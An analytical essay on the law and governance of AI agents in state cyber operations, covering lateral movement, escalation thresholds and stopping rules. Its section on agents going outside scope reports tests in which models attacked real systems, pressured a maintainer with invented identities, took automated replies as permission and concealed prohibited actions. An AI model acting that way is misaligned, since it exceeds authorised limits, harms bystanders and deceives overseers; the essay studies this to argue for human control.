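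Suppose the agent passes through the freight company's booking system, which is in a third country. In Wright's view, this does not breach sovereignty. In the African Union's view, the breach occurs when the agent gets in. On Schmitt and Vihul's approach, it depends on what the agent does there and what happens to the system. Because these positions conflict, the agent cannot look up a correct answer even if it knows which country the system is in. The government has to decide which legal position it will defend and which states it is prepared to offend, so it should tell the agent beforehand which countries it may enter.

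Moving to another machine may also turn a defensive operation into an offensive one. Schmitt treats an autonomous response as defensive if it disables the infrastructure an attacker is using, but as offensive if it goes on to other infrastructure, even when the motive is defence. An agent that follows an intruder from server to server could therefore begin an offensive operation without any change in its instructions.

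### Adding devices under Dutch and American law

Dutch law directly addresses targets that keep changing machines. Under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, the services need the responsible minister's permission to break into a computer, and an independent committee, the TIB, must find that permission lawful before they begin. This process worked awkwardly against foreign hacking groups, which move between servers they rent or have taken over.

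A temporary act, in force since July 2024 and due to last four years, relaxed the procedure for investigating countries that run offensive cyber programmes against Dutch interests. If the services find that the hostile group is using other devices, they may add them to the operation without getting the TIB's approval for each one. In exchange, a second independent body, the CTIVD, supervises the operation as it runs and can order the services to stop. The act also moved scrutiny of an intrusion's technical risks from before the operation to during it.

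American police work under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since December 2016, the rule has let a judge issue a warrant for a remote search of computers outside the judge's own district if someone has used technology to conceal the computers' location, or if an investigation of certain hacking crimes involves damaged computers in at least five districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the people whose property they searched. The rule's drafters left the courts to decide how precisely a warrant must describe computers that nobody has yet identified.

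When the Justice Department proposed the change, it did not claim that it would authorise searches abroad. But officers cannot always tell whether a computer is abroad before they search it. In a 2015 investigation of a child abuse website, before the rule changed, the FBI reportedly used a single warrant to search more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. The users had hidden their locations, so the FBI learned which country each computer was in only by searching it. An agent that enters a machine to find out where it is has the same problem, because it gets the answer only after it has entered.

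As an operation expands, the Dutch act lets the services follow a group across devices nobody had listed and relies on a supervisor to intervene, whereas Rule 41 works best when a judge can define a class of computers in advance. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers under a series of warrants. The FBI had tested the commands first, and it did not use one infected computer to get into the next.

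Neither law was written with agents in mind, and neither governs military operations. An agent's speed would weaken the Dutch arrangement more. If a team adds a few servers a week, a supervisor can stop the operation while it is in progress, but if an agent adds a hundred overnight, the supervisor can only review them afterwards. A service could avoid this by limiting how many devices the agent may add before a person reviews them. The PlugX approach suits an agent well, but only for identical actions on similar machines, which lateral movement rarely involves.

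### Agents that went outside their scope

Rules about which systems an agent may enter are useful only if the agent follows them even when they keep it from reaching its goal. The best public evidence on this is two results AISI published in 2026, one from a real incident and one from a simulation.

In July, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on two simulated networks. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack. AISI had given the agents real internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters that block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer.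 The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These totals do not show how often this would happen elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI notes that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed, and it cannot yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

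The most useful detail for a cyber service is that, by OpenAI's own account of the tests, the agents never received explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. They had access for one purpose and used it for another. A service could make the same mistake by letting its agent pass through the hosting company's network to reach the command server without telling it not to use anything else it finds there. One of AISI's agents also left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used, so a limit on one agent may fail if another has already created a way around it.

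*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) followed up on these events with 100 simulated scenarios, each run five times. The agent had to solve a difficult hacking exercise with a specified target, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the agent touched, so it could not harm anyone. AISI again switched off the developer's cyber filters.

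Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried it in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures include attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. Some runs ended before the agent could get that far, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. But the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often an agent would stray on an ordinary mission. The model also sometimes noticed that its surroundings were artificial, which may have made it bolder.

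In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had most often misbehaved, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut the most severe behaviour from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A service should therefore give its agent a closed list of what it may touch, rather than only a list of what it may not. An 8% failure rate in the hardest cases is still too high when a failure would mean intruding into a stranger's systems, so the service also needs network controls that the agent cannot change.

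In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes did so after noting that the message was probably automated. A person could have refused these requests, but nobody was there to answer them, and the default reply could be read as consent. The two older models never asked, so a service also cannot depend on the agent to recognise every boundary.

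Operators cannot depend on the agent's own account afterwards. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that in separate AISI tests, every model at least sometimes tried to take a prohibited or out-of-scope action, at rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that the models often failed to admit it when questioned. People can also mislead the agent. Anthropic found that in the misconfigured tests behind its own incidents, the model's instructions had described a simulation without internet access. An agent in that position may sincerely report that it is still inside its limits. Independent records of its connections are better evidence of where it has been.

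### When crossing a boundary needs a new decision

A service needs a rule that a person can apply quickly and that doesn't require approval for every machine. Before the agent enters a system, or uses one in a new way, a person should make a new decision if any of these is true:

- the system belongs to someone whose systems the existing approval does not cover
- it is in a country the approval does not cover
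- people depend on it for something the approving official did not consider, such as medical care or wages
- the agent would be using it for a purpose the approval does not include

If the agent cannot establish one of these facts, it should assume the boundary has been crossed and ask an operator. Otherwise it could cross a boundary because it lacked information. A move that changes none of the four can go ahead while an operator watches.

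The four changes do not all need approval from the same official. A commander can usually decide about a new owner or a new dependency. A new country raises questions of foreign policy, so that decision should go to whoever in government can answer for the consequences, as Canada's foreign minister does for active cyber operations. A new purpose may make it a different operation that needs a new authorisation. Whoever decides should see the target system's owner, country and function, with the source of each fact, and silence or an automatic reply must not count as approval.

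On shared infrastructure, nearly every step crosses a boundary, so stopping for approval at each one may be impractical. Preparation can avoid many of these stops. In the fictional case, the week of mapping should produce a list of the owners along the likely route, so the commander can consider them together before the agent moves. The agent then needs to stop only if something has changed or it meets a system that is not on the list. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign reportedly kept for themselves the approval to use stolen credentials to go further, which suggests that even people with little concern for their victims find some stops practical.

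Some operations will still miss their chance when the agent stops for approval, because access may close while an official reviews the request. A commander can plan for this by approving a narrow alternative in advance, such as moving to one named machine belonging to the hosting company. A general permission to do whatever is necessary would let the agent make the decision that the rule is meant to reserve for a person.

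An agent that cannot contact anyone, as might happen to an ECHOTRIBBLE agent passing through civilian networks, should stop at the first boundary that people have not approved. The agent in the fictional case can report back. Suppose it finds that the quickest route to the command server runs through a machine that the mapping listed as the hosting company's but that belongs to the payroll processor. Under the rule, the agent stops and reports who owns the machine. The commander can then choose a slower route or, after considering the effect on the payroll firm, decide that the operation justifies going through its machine.

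## Raising the effects from spying to disruption or damage

When the agent in the fictional case reaches the command server, the access that lets it copy the unit's orders will usually also let it alter or delete them, or shut the server down. Moving from spying to disruption or damage may take a single instruction, but it is probably the biggest legal and political step in the operation. Espionage that barely affects a system is generally lawful between states, while an outage may breach international law and invite a response.

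The foreign unit may react before the service moves from spying to disruption or damage. If its technicians find the intruder during the week of mapping, they will see someone who could cut their communications and will have to guess whether that person means to. An official who approves deep access to a military system for spying should expect the other side to prepare for sabotage.

### Where spying ends

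Official definitions don't clearly separate collecting information from causing effects. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret 2012 directive that later leaked, defined collection by its primary purpose and included actions essential to it, such as avoiding detection, "even if they create cyber effects". Under the August 2026 memorandum on companies that act against foreign criminal groups, a surveillance operation may include manipulation or temporary disruption that isn't meant to cause physical effects or make infrastructure less usable, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026).

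Some allowance of this kind is necessary, because an intruder who could not alter log files would soon be caught, but it gives an agent a lot of discretion. Suppose the agent disables the hosting company's monitoring software for a week to avoid being reported. On a loose reading this is still spying, even though it leaves the freight company and the payroll processor without that protection against other intruders. The official who approves the collection should list the side effects the agent may cause while hiding, and the agent should ask before causing any others.

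### Four thresholds in international law

Once a state goes beyond collection, four legal thresholds matter.

| Threshold | Roughly what crosses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Coercing another state over matters it may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy | The operation is unlawful even if nothing breaks |
| Use of force | Scale and effects comparable to physical force, such as damage, injury or death | The operation breaches the UN Charter unless an exception such as self-defence applies |
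| Armed attack | On most states' view, only the gravest uses of force | The victim may use force in self-defence |
| Attack, in the law of war | Violence against the adversary; lawyers dispute whether loss of function is enough | The wartime duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm apply |

The terms "attack" and "armed attack" are easy to confuse. An armed attack can start a war, whereas the rules on attacks govern how the parties fight it.

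Britain's examples of a cyber armed attack are interference with a nuclear reactor that causes widespread loss of life, and the disabling of air traffic control so that a civilian aircraft crashes. Few operations are that destructive. But *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* notes that the United States treats any use of force as an armed attack, so it could claim a right to respond with force where most states would not. An official who approves effects therefore needs to know what the target state counts as an armed attack, as well as what the government's own lawyers think.

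In peacetime, the two-day outage would probably not be a use of force, because it destroys nothing and directly injures nobody. Whether it is an intervention depends on the meaning of coercion. The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is that a coercive act must force a state to act, or refrain from acting, against its will. Australia asks whether the operation effectively deprives a state of control over inherently sovereign matters. Directing its own troops is surely one of those matters, so the outage could be an intervention under Australia's definition and lawful under the Manual's.

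Intention matters in deciding whether an operation is an intervention but, on the usual view, not in deciding whether it is a use of force. If the agent switched off the data centre's cooling by mistake and the heat destroyed the equipment, the state might have used force unlawfully even though nobody decided to. Telling an agent not to use force is therefore weak protection. The service has to keep the agent away from equipment that can cause physical damage, unless a person has approved that risk.

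### Who may approve effects in the United States

Most of what outsiders know in detail about American approval rules comes from the leaked Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which President Obama signed in October 2012. EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, had requested the text under freedom of information law (EPIC, 2013). The NSA refused to release it and the White House published only a summary, but the journalist Glenn Greenwald then posted it at the Guardian.

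PPD-20 required the president's specific approval for any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant damage to property, serious economic impact, serious harm to American foreign policy, and significant action against the United States in response. The test depended on an operation's likely results, whatever the operation was called, so it covered spying too. An agency that wanted only to copy files from a fragile control system needed the president's approval if the attempt was reasonably likely to have one of these consequences.

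The head of the agency running the operation judged whether such consequences were likely. This is a weak point if an agent prepares the estimate, because an estimate that is too low keeps the question from reaching the president. Two of the five consequences, retaliation and diplomatic harm, also depend on how foreign leaders will react, which a network scan cannot establish.

If there was no time to ask the president, the directive let the Secretary of Defense, or another agency head with the necessary authority, act to stop an imminent threat or a continuing attack. Even then, the action had to be non-lethal, limited in magnitude, scope and duration, and unlikely to have significant consequences. The official had to report it to the president as soon as feasible.

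President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* reported critics' complaints that consultation among agencies under the directive caused needless delay. Its replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), is classified, and the public evidence about it varies in quality. The Pentagon's general counsel said on the record that it delegates "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations, according to MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*. WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* reported that the federal government's chief information security officer called the new process much quicker and said it gave more authority to the people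 who need to make the decisions.

The threshold is known only from unnamed sources, who told the Washington Post that the military no longer needed drawn-out approval for actions that would not amount to a use of force, kill anyone, destroy anything or do serious economic damage (reproduced in PJ Media, 2018). If that list is complete, it leaves out retaliation and diplomatic harm, the two consequences in PPD-20 that most needed a politician's judgment. The full text may well deal with them elsewhere.

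Biden administration officials prepared a revised version of the memorandum. According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, an unnamed official said that the Defense Department would have to send the White House details of planned operations well in advance, and that other agencies could object through a "documented dispute resolution process". The State Department had won some of these concessions. Because the memorandum is secret, outsiders cannot tell with confidence whether the second Trump administration has changed it again.

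The administration's public documents show that it is more willing to use agents and to involve companies. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, it promises to adopt "agentic AI" to scale network defence and disruption. Under the August memorandum, a company needs written approval for each operation from two executive directors appointed by the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) reports that the directors cannot approve operations with "Critical Outcomes", meaning those likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack.

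That ceiling is higher than PPD-20's. It leaves out serious economic impact, retaliation and damage to foreign relations, so two officials could in principle approve disabling a payment network that a foreign city relies on, if the operation is unlikely to hurt anyone and falls short of force. Other rules may fill part of the gap. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* (2026) reports that the directors had 60 days to settle procedures, including how to avoid conflicts with the State Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies. Those procedures should specify who considers economic and diplomatic harm, since the directors' own departments are responsible mainly for law enforcement and domestic security.

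### Who may approve effects in Britain

In its 2023 account, Britain's National Cyber Force commits to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. Calibration is the most relevant of these principles to effects, because it concerns how large an impact the force seeks and how others may react. But the force has not published the point at which a larger effect needs approval from a minister instead of a commander, or from several ministers instead of one.

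The Intelligence Services Act 1994 is more definite where it applies. Under section 7, the Secretary of State may authorise GCHQ or SIS to do things abroad for which their staff could otherwise be liable in Britain. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the service's functions and that arrangements exist to keep their likely consequences reasonable. An authorisation can cover a single act, a described class of acts or a whole operation, and lasts six months unless the minister renews it.

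A minister could therefore authorise disruption of "servers that the unit uses" without considering the command server, its neighbours or the forty-eight hours. A Judicial Commissioner must approve a hacking warrant under the 2016 Act beforehand, but does not have to approve this authorisation. Moving from collection to disruption can mean less prior judicial scrutiny, although the possible harm is greater. The force also works for the Defence Secretary, and it is not public which operations follow the 1994 Act and which follow military orders. A minister who wants to control effects has to write the limits into the authorisation.

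### Comparing unlike things

Whoever approves an effect normally has to find it proportionate, and what they must compare depends on the situation. In an attack during war, the commander compares expected civilian harm with the military advantage. In self-defence, the government compares its force with what it needs to end the attack. A state responding to a lesser wrong compares its response with the injury it suffered. In each case, the things compared have no common unit. A payroll clerk's lost day can't be measured on the same scale as a delayed order to a tank company, so someone has to judge how much of one is worth accepting for the other.

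Courts accept that such judgments are inexact. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) discusses a 1978 arbitration over air routes. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal found the threat not "clearly disproportionate", although it covered far more traffic than the French refusal. Margulies infers that a wronged state deserves some latitude, since a state that had to match the injury exactly would be too cautious and respond too weakly to change anyone's behaviour.

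The kind of interest at stake also matters. Margulies suggests that the United States would have gone too far if it had disrupted French policing or financial networks over a dispute about planes. The International Court of Justice likewise ruled against Czechoslovakia for diverting the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. Czechoslovakia's interest was financial, but the diversion affected Hungary's share of the river. An agent that only counted disabled machines would miss the difference between these interests.

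States could try to settle proportionality in advance by capping the harm the agent may cause, such as an hour's interruption for any civilian firm in the fictional case. As with the casualty limit in Schmitt and Thurnher's tank example, the right cap depends on a military advantage that can change. If the foreign unit receives orders on the second day to return to barracks, even forty minutes without payroll could be excessive. The cap therefore needs a second condition that ends the agent's authority once the expected advantage is gone, and someone must be able to find out when that happens.

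Several operations can each stay under the ceiling on effects and still do too much together. Margulies argues that the victim of many small cyber attacks may add them up when it decides how to respond. If twenty of a state's agents each cause an hour of disruption in the same country, its government may respond to the full twenty hours, so someone has to track the total.

An agent may also misjudge the harm it has caused. Margulies cites a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did tend to survive, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. An agent that learned from past outages could similarly conclude that clinics cope well without their computers, when they coped because nurses worked all night with paper records.

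Deciding in advance is easiest to justify for a sudden attack. Margulies imagines that one country, Ruritania, launches an all-out cyber attack on the power grid of another, Arcadia, which has no time to ask whether firewalls or milder measures would be enough. He argues that Arcadia may test this beforehand and set its agent to respond accordingly. If a Ruritanian attack had instead damaged machinery at one defence plant, he would let Arcadia strike the controls of several such plants, or briefly cut power to the military alone, but not destroy the whole grid.

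That argument is reasonable for a defender with seconds to act, but much weaker for a service that has spent weeks planning an outage. Even for the defender, it justifies only a range of targets and durations that people have examined, and the agent would still be guessing if the attack did not resemble the tests. A ceiling on harm is worth having as an outer limit, but it does not show that the harm below it is worth causing.

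### Countermeasures

A state harmed by another state's breach of international law may sometimes respond with a countermeasure, an act that would be unlawful without that breach. The countermeasure must aim to make the other state meet its obligations, so revenge does not qualify. It should normally be temporary, and it must end once the other state complies. It must also be proportionate, respect fundamental human rights and, in the view of many experts, stay below the use of force. The harmed state should usually warn the other state first, unless a warning would defeat the purpose. On the usual view, a state cannot take countermeasures against a criminal gang that no state is responsible for.

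An agent can help to meet some of these conditions by keeping a response within technical limits, choosing a reversible method, and recording what happened. Others require a government decision. Deciding that another state has broken the law is an accusation, even if nobody publishes it, and the government has to be ready to defend it. A warning passes between governments, and only a government can decide which of its own obligations to suspend and what the other state would have to do to satisfy it.

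These conditions make automatic retaliation, or "hack-back", harder to justify than a planned operation. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* argues that planners generally know an offensive operation's expected effects in advance and can design the tool to stay lawful, whereas an automatic response would need to make complex legal and factual assessments by itself. Bias could distort those assessments, and Margulies warns that an agent trained on reports about familiar culprits such as Iran may blame Iran for someone else's intrusion.

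The NSA reportedly developed, or at least sought, a system that would detect malicious traffic and counterattack without a human decision (Deeks 2020, *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*). A state doesn't need automatic counterattacks to defend itself, because an agent can block hostile traffic within the state's own networks without permission from anyone abroad.

A government facing a long campaign can prepare to respond faster without handing the legal judgment to the agent. Ministers could find that a named state's continuing operations breach the law, warn that state, and approve a short list of reversible measures for a month. The agent could then start one of them when the next wave arrives, provided it reliably recognises the wave as part of the same campaign. If the attack comes from an unfamiliar source, the agent should defend and report.

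In the fictional case, the minister could call the outage a countermeasure only if the foreign state had already wronged the minister's state. Otherwise, the minister would have to argue that the outage breaks no rule of international law, which is much easier under Britain's view of sovereignty than under France's.

### Whether people have prevented escalation

Rival states have hacked each other for decades, and this has rarely led to a serious confrontation. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* attributes this partly to human operators, who kept effects limited, and to governments, which could pause, redirect or abort an operation if a rival reacted badly. An AI agent could weaken this restraint by misreading a signal or acting before one arrives.

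Suppose the foreign unit switches to a backup link an hour into the outage. An agent might treat this as resistance and look for a way to cut that link too. Meanwhile, the foreign government may have offered through an embassy to withdraw the unit if the interference stops. The agent would not see this offer on the hosting company's network, and it could cut the backup link within minutes, while the diplomats need several hours to discuss the offer. If both sides use agents, each may respond to the other's last move before any official knows that an exchange has begun.

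The most dangerous misunderstanding would involve nuclear weapons. An operation might spread into the systems a rival uses to command its nuclear forces, or only appear to target them, and the rival would have to decide what was happening before anyone could explain. Just Security recommends that states promise never to use highly autonomous agents against such systems. This promise is better than requiring human approval, because the approving official could be wrong about which systems are part of nuclear command.

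It is hard to establish how much people contributed to past restraint. Cyber operations may have stayed contained because many of them achieved little, or because rivals had no interest in a war. Skilled labour was also scarce, which forced states to choose their operations whatever their intentions. Just Security cites Jon Bateman's finding that Russian operations in Ukraine became markedly cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the initial technical resources ran out. Agents would ease this shortage even if officers remained as cautious as before. Just Security doubts that agents will overturn the basic calculation that keeps rivals below serious escalation, and is more concerned about frequent attacks on military systems with tools whose failures people understand poorly.

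A counterargument is that agents can hold to fixed limits better than people can. An officer may want revenge for an attack on a colleague's network, or may extend an outage because it is going well and a promotion is near, whereas an agent has no career to advance. If someone sets a forty-eight-hour limit, software can end the outage on time, and a rival may find consistently limited operations easier to interpret.

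This is a good argument for giving an agent limits and having software enforce them. But the AISI tests showed that a language model does not always follow its instructions, so controls outside the agent have to enforce the limits. The reply also covers only half of calibration. People who calibrate an operation sometimes do less than their orders allow because the political situation has changed, or decide that a limit that made sense a few days earlier has become dangerous. In those cases, keeping to the limit is a mistake. An agent that cannot exceed the current level, combined with a person who decides whether to raise it, addresses both problems.

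### Parliaments and ministries

Democratic oversight is another reason for a named person to decide. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that legislatures have been losing influence over military action as it shifts to smaller operations that the public seldom notices. Many constitutions let the executive respond to sudden attacks without asking parliament first. Autonomous tools could add to this problem by bringing a country close to conflict before its legislators know an exchange has started.

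Deeks expects decisions to move away from foreign, justice and intelligence ministries towards defence ministries, which would own the tools. A foreign ministry can object to a planned outage if it has six hours to comment, but if an agent decides in six seconds, the ministry has influence only if it helped write the agent's rules.

*H.R. 2810*, the US defence authorisation bill for 2018, required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. That is quick for an operation that people plan over months, but an agent that raises the effects of an operation on its own could do so several times within 48 hours, and the committees would learn about a confrontation when it was already well advanced. Congress also waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13, the memorandum that governs who approves these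 operations.

When a commander decides to move from spying to disruption or damage, a legislative committee can ask the commander what they knew, which risks they considered and why they didn't wait. If the agent makes that move under a general order, the committee is left to examine the order, which someone may have signed a year earlier for a different situation. Secrecy doesn't prevent this questioning, because a service can identify the official to a cleared committee without telling the public.

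A name does little if the committee never hears of the operation or cannot understand it, so Deeks also wants legislatures to build technical expertise and consider laws limiting autonomous cyber tools. She would have civilian officials and lawyers from several agencies help write the rules for using these tools. That would restore some of the consultation that critics of PPD-20 found too slow, but at a stage when delay does less harm. Just Security similarly recommends requiring executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations by the most capable agents, as American rules on covert action already do for other sensitive operations.

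### Which increases must return to a person

The person who approved the current level of effects cannot be assumed to have approved the next one. An agent should stop and ask before any of these increases:

- from collecting information to causing any effect beyond the side effects that an official has listed
- from an effect that operators can reverse to one that they cannot
- from disrupting information to causing physical consequences, such as overheating equipment or cutting power
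- from an effect on the approved target to one that outsiders would feel more severely, or for longer, than the approving official accepted
- from defending the state's own networks to causing effects in another country's, including the start of a countermeasure that ministers have not already approved

The commander can decide on most of these increases within limits a minister has set. A minister or head of government should decide personally if the increase could kill or injure people, could reasonably look like a use of force to the target state, or is likely to bring serious retaliation or economic damage. The last two are included because a rival's reaction is itself a consequence of the operation, as PPD-20 rightly recognised. The official should see a range of likely outcomes and the worst plausible one, prepared by people who do not rely on the agent's estimate alone.

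An emergency can justify letting a lower official decide to cause more severe effects, on the terms PPD-20 sets, but it cannot justify letting the agent decide. If nobody answers the agent's request for approval, the agent should keep the effects at or below the approved level.

Some changes that look like escalation do not need a new decision. If the foreign unit restarts its server after six hours, the agent may take it down again, because the target, method, effect and two-day limit have not changed. If the unit replaces the server with one that can only be stopped by erasing it, the commander has to decide, and should also ask the minister, who approved an outage but no destruction.

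## Stopping the operation

In the fictional case, the plan is for the agent to restore the command server at the forty-eighth hour. The plan doesn't cover what happens if something goes wrong on the first night, how to tell whether the outage has worked, or whether the agent's software stays in the data centre afterwards.

### Four decisions to stop

An order to stop can mean pausing, aborting, declaring the aim achieved or withdrawing, and these have different consequences.

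A pause stops the agent from taking further actions and lets people resume the operation later, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the operator pauses the agent an hour into the outage, the command server stays offline, and so does any payroll machine the agent has disabled by mistake. The order therefore has to specify whether the effects should end too.

Aborting an operation means giving up its aim because the operation has gone wrong, has become unlawful or is no longer worth the risk. An abort should end the approval, so that a second attempt needs a new one.

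Someone may also declare that the operation has achieved its aim. An agent can confirm that the server no longer responds, but the unit may have switched to radios, and only intelligence from elsewhere would show whether it can still direct its troops. An operation can also succeed early. If a two-day outage is meant to cover one troop movement and the movement finishes after thirty hours, the other eighteen hours put bystanders at risk without serving the aim. An agent given only the two-day limit will use all of it, so the commander should check at set times during the outage whether the aim has been met.

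Withdrawing involves separate choices about removing tools, restoring systems and leaving access in place. Removing the tools protects the service's methods but may also delete records that an inquiry would need, so the service should copy those first. Leaving access in place is close to starting a new operation, because it keeps open the option to spy or attack again, and technicians who find the software will guess at its purpose. The minister approved two days offline and nothing after that, so the commander should not leave access in place without asking the minister.

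### When the law requires a stop

In an armed conflict, Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Their opportunities to do so depend on the weapon. Some cruise missiles fly for about 100 minutes, but operators can call one off in that time only if its designers allowed for it. A state that plants software in a network weeks before it takes effect has many more chances to stop it.

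The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* in 2001. Under these articles, a state must end its countermeasures as soon as the other state has met its obligations, which include ending the wrong and making reparation. The harmed state must suspend its countermeasures if the wrong has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states, provided the other state takes part in good faith.

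The agent would see none of this on the hosting company's network. A foreign ministry learns of it from an embassy or a court, and someone has to tell the operators. If the operators cannot reach the agent, it will continue a countermeasure that has become unlawful. They may also have to remove the agent's foothold in the network if the intrusion was lawful only as part of the countermeasure.

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a British equipment-interference warrant lapses after six months unless the authorities renew it, and an urgent one lapses after the fifth working day. To renew an intelligence service's warrant, the Secretary of State must personally conclude that it is still necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve. An official may sign a new warrant when the minister cannot, but as the law stood in 2023, the minister had to sign a renewal personally.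 Expiry removes the legal authority for the hacking but does not switch off the agent, so the service has to build the same deadline into its software.

When a commissioner refuses an urgent warrant, anything that the service could not practicably stop remains lawful under section 110 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. This makes sense for a team that needs an hour to get out of a system, but it could also favour a service that sends a software agent it cannot recall. A commissioner might answer that the service could practicably have built a recallable agent, although section 110 does not settle the point.

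### When only the agent can see the problem

Article 57 does not specify to whom a problem must "become apparent". It is therefore unclear whether this condition is met if a clinic moves its booking system onto the affected equipment on the second day of the outage and only the agent detects it.

On a narrow reading, a fact becomes "apparent" only when a person knows it. When states negotiated the Protocol, Brazil proposed the wording "if they perceive" and later explained that it understood "apparent" to mean becoming aware or realising. Some scholars accordingly limit the duty to stop an attack to attackers who are fully aware that it is unlawful, and treat carelessness under the separate duty to verify the target. An agent's log entry would not count as awareness on this reading.

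Under the narrow reading, a service could avoid the duty to stop by building an agent that seldom reports. Lawyers who have applied the rule to cyber operations close much of this gap by requiring the attacker to monitor an attack for as long as feasible. In one of their examples, a state plants software in an enemy's military network before a war. After the war begins, the state approves activating it, and a component of the software detects that the enemy has recently connected its emergency services to the same network. The state must suspend the attack until it is satisfied, perhaps after further reconnaissance, that the harm would be proportionate. The state therefore has to act on what the software discovers, though the example seems to assume that the discovery is reported back to the state.

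Britain's position creates another gap in the duty to cancel. When it ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty applies only to those with "the authority and the practical possibility" of cancelling. An operator who has lost contact with the agent has the authority but no practical way to use it. The agent could stop, but it lacks the authority unless someone has granted it.

The most sensible solution is to place the duty on the people who plan and approve the operation. They know beforehand which discoveries would oblige a person to stop it, and they can ensure that any such discovery either reaches someone in time or makes the agent stop by itself. If they could feasibly have done this and chose not to, their claim that no reason to stop became apparent is weak. This is an inference from the duty to monitor, and a government that prefers the narrow reading could dispute it.

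### Why an agent may stop but not resume

A service can go further than Article 57 and let its agent stop on mere suspicion. The agent might estimate a one-in-five chance that some new traffic belongs to a clinic, which may be too low to make anything "apparent" under the article. But stopping by mistake usually loses the service time, surprise or an opportunity, while continuing by mistake harms patients. To stop, the agent only has to recognise that the question of excessive harm has come up, without deciding how much harm would be excessive.

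British warrant law already makes stopping easier than starting. A minister must personally decide to issue a bulk equipment-interference warrant, but under section 189 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* a senior official acting for the minister may cancel it at any time. Nobody can renew a cancelled warrant, so restarting takes a new decision. Similarly, an official who adds a name to a targeted warrant must consider the addition necessary and proportionate, and normally has to notify a commissioner, but removing a name requires neither. These provisions give people the power to stop or narrow an operation. Giving machines that power would be a further step, but the same reasoning applies.

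A person has to decide whether to resume, because the agent stopped over something the original approval did not cover. An agent that can resume on its own may also be too quick to conclude that the problem has gone away, since resuming brings it closer to its goal. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to continue. Taking the server down again after the foreign unit restarts it doesn't count as resuming, because the operation never stopped.

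If an agent may stop freely, an adversary who learns what makes it stop can fake the signal, for instance by labelling a military server as a clinic's. People can usually check the label and resume the operation after some delay. The risk is greater when lives on the service's own side depend on the outage. If the outage protects soldiers crossing a river, an agent that quits over one doubtful signal might get them killed. In such cases, the commander should decide in advance how much evidence will end the outage and have someone available to answer the agent at once. Even then, the commander may not tell the agent to carry on with an attack that has clearly become unlawful.

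### When halting does the harm

Stopping immediately is sometimes more dangerous than letting the agent continue. Suppose the agent isolates the command server by changing the settings on network equipment that the freight company and the payroll processor also use. If the operator stops it after it has deleted the old settings but before it has written the new ones, both firms lose their connections, whereas another thirty seconds of work would have kept them running. Stopping the agent while it restores the server's files during withdrawal can cause similar harm.

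A service may have to keep hacking for a short time in order to end an operation, and British law allows for this. A commissioner who refuses an urgent warrant may authorise further interference with the equipment so that the service can end what it is doing.

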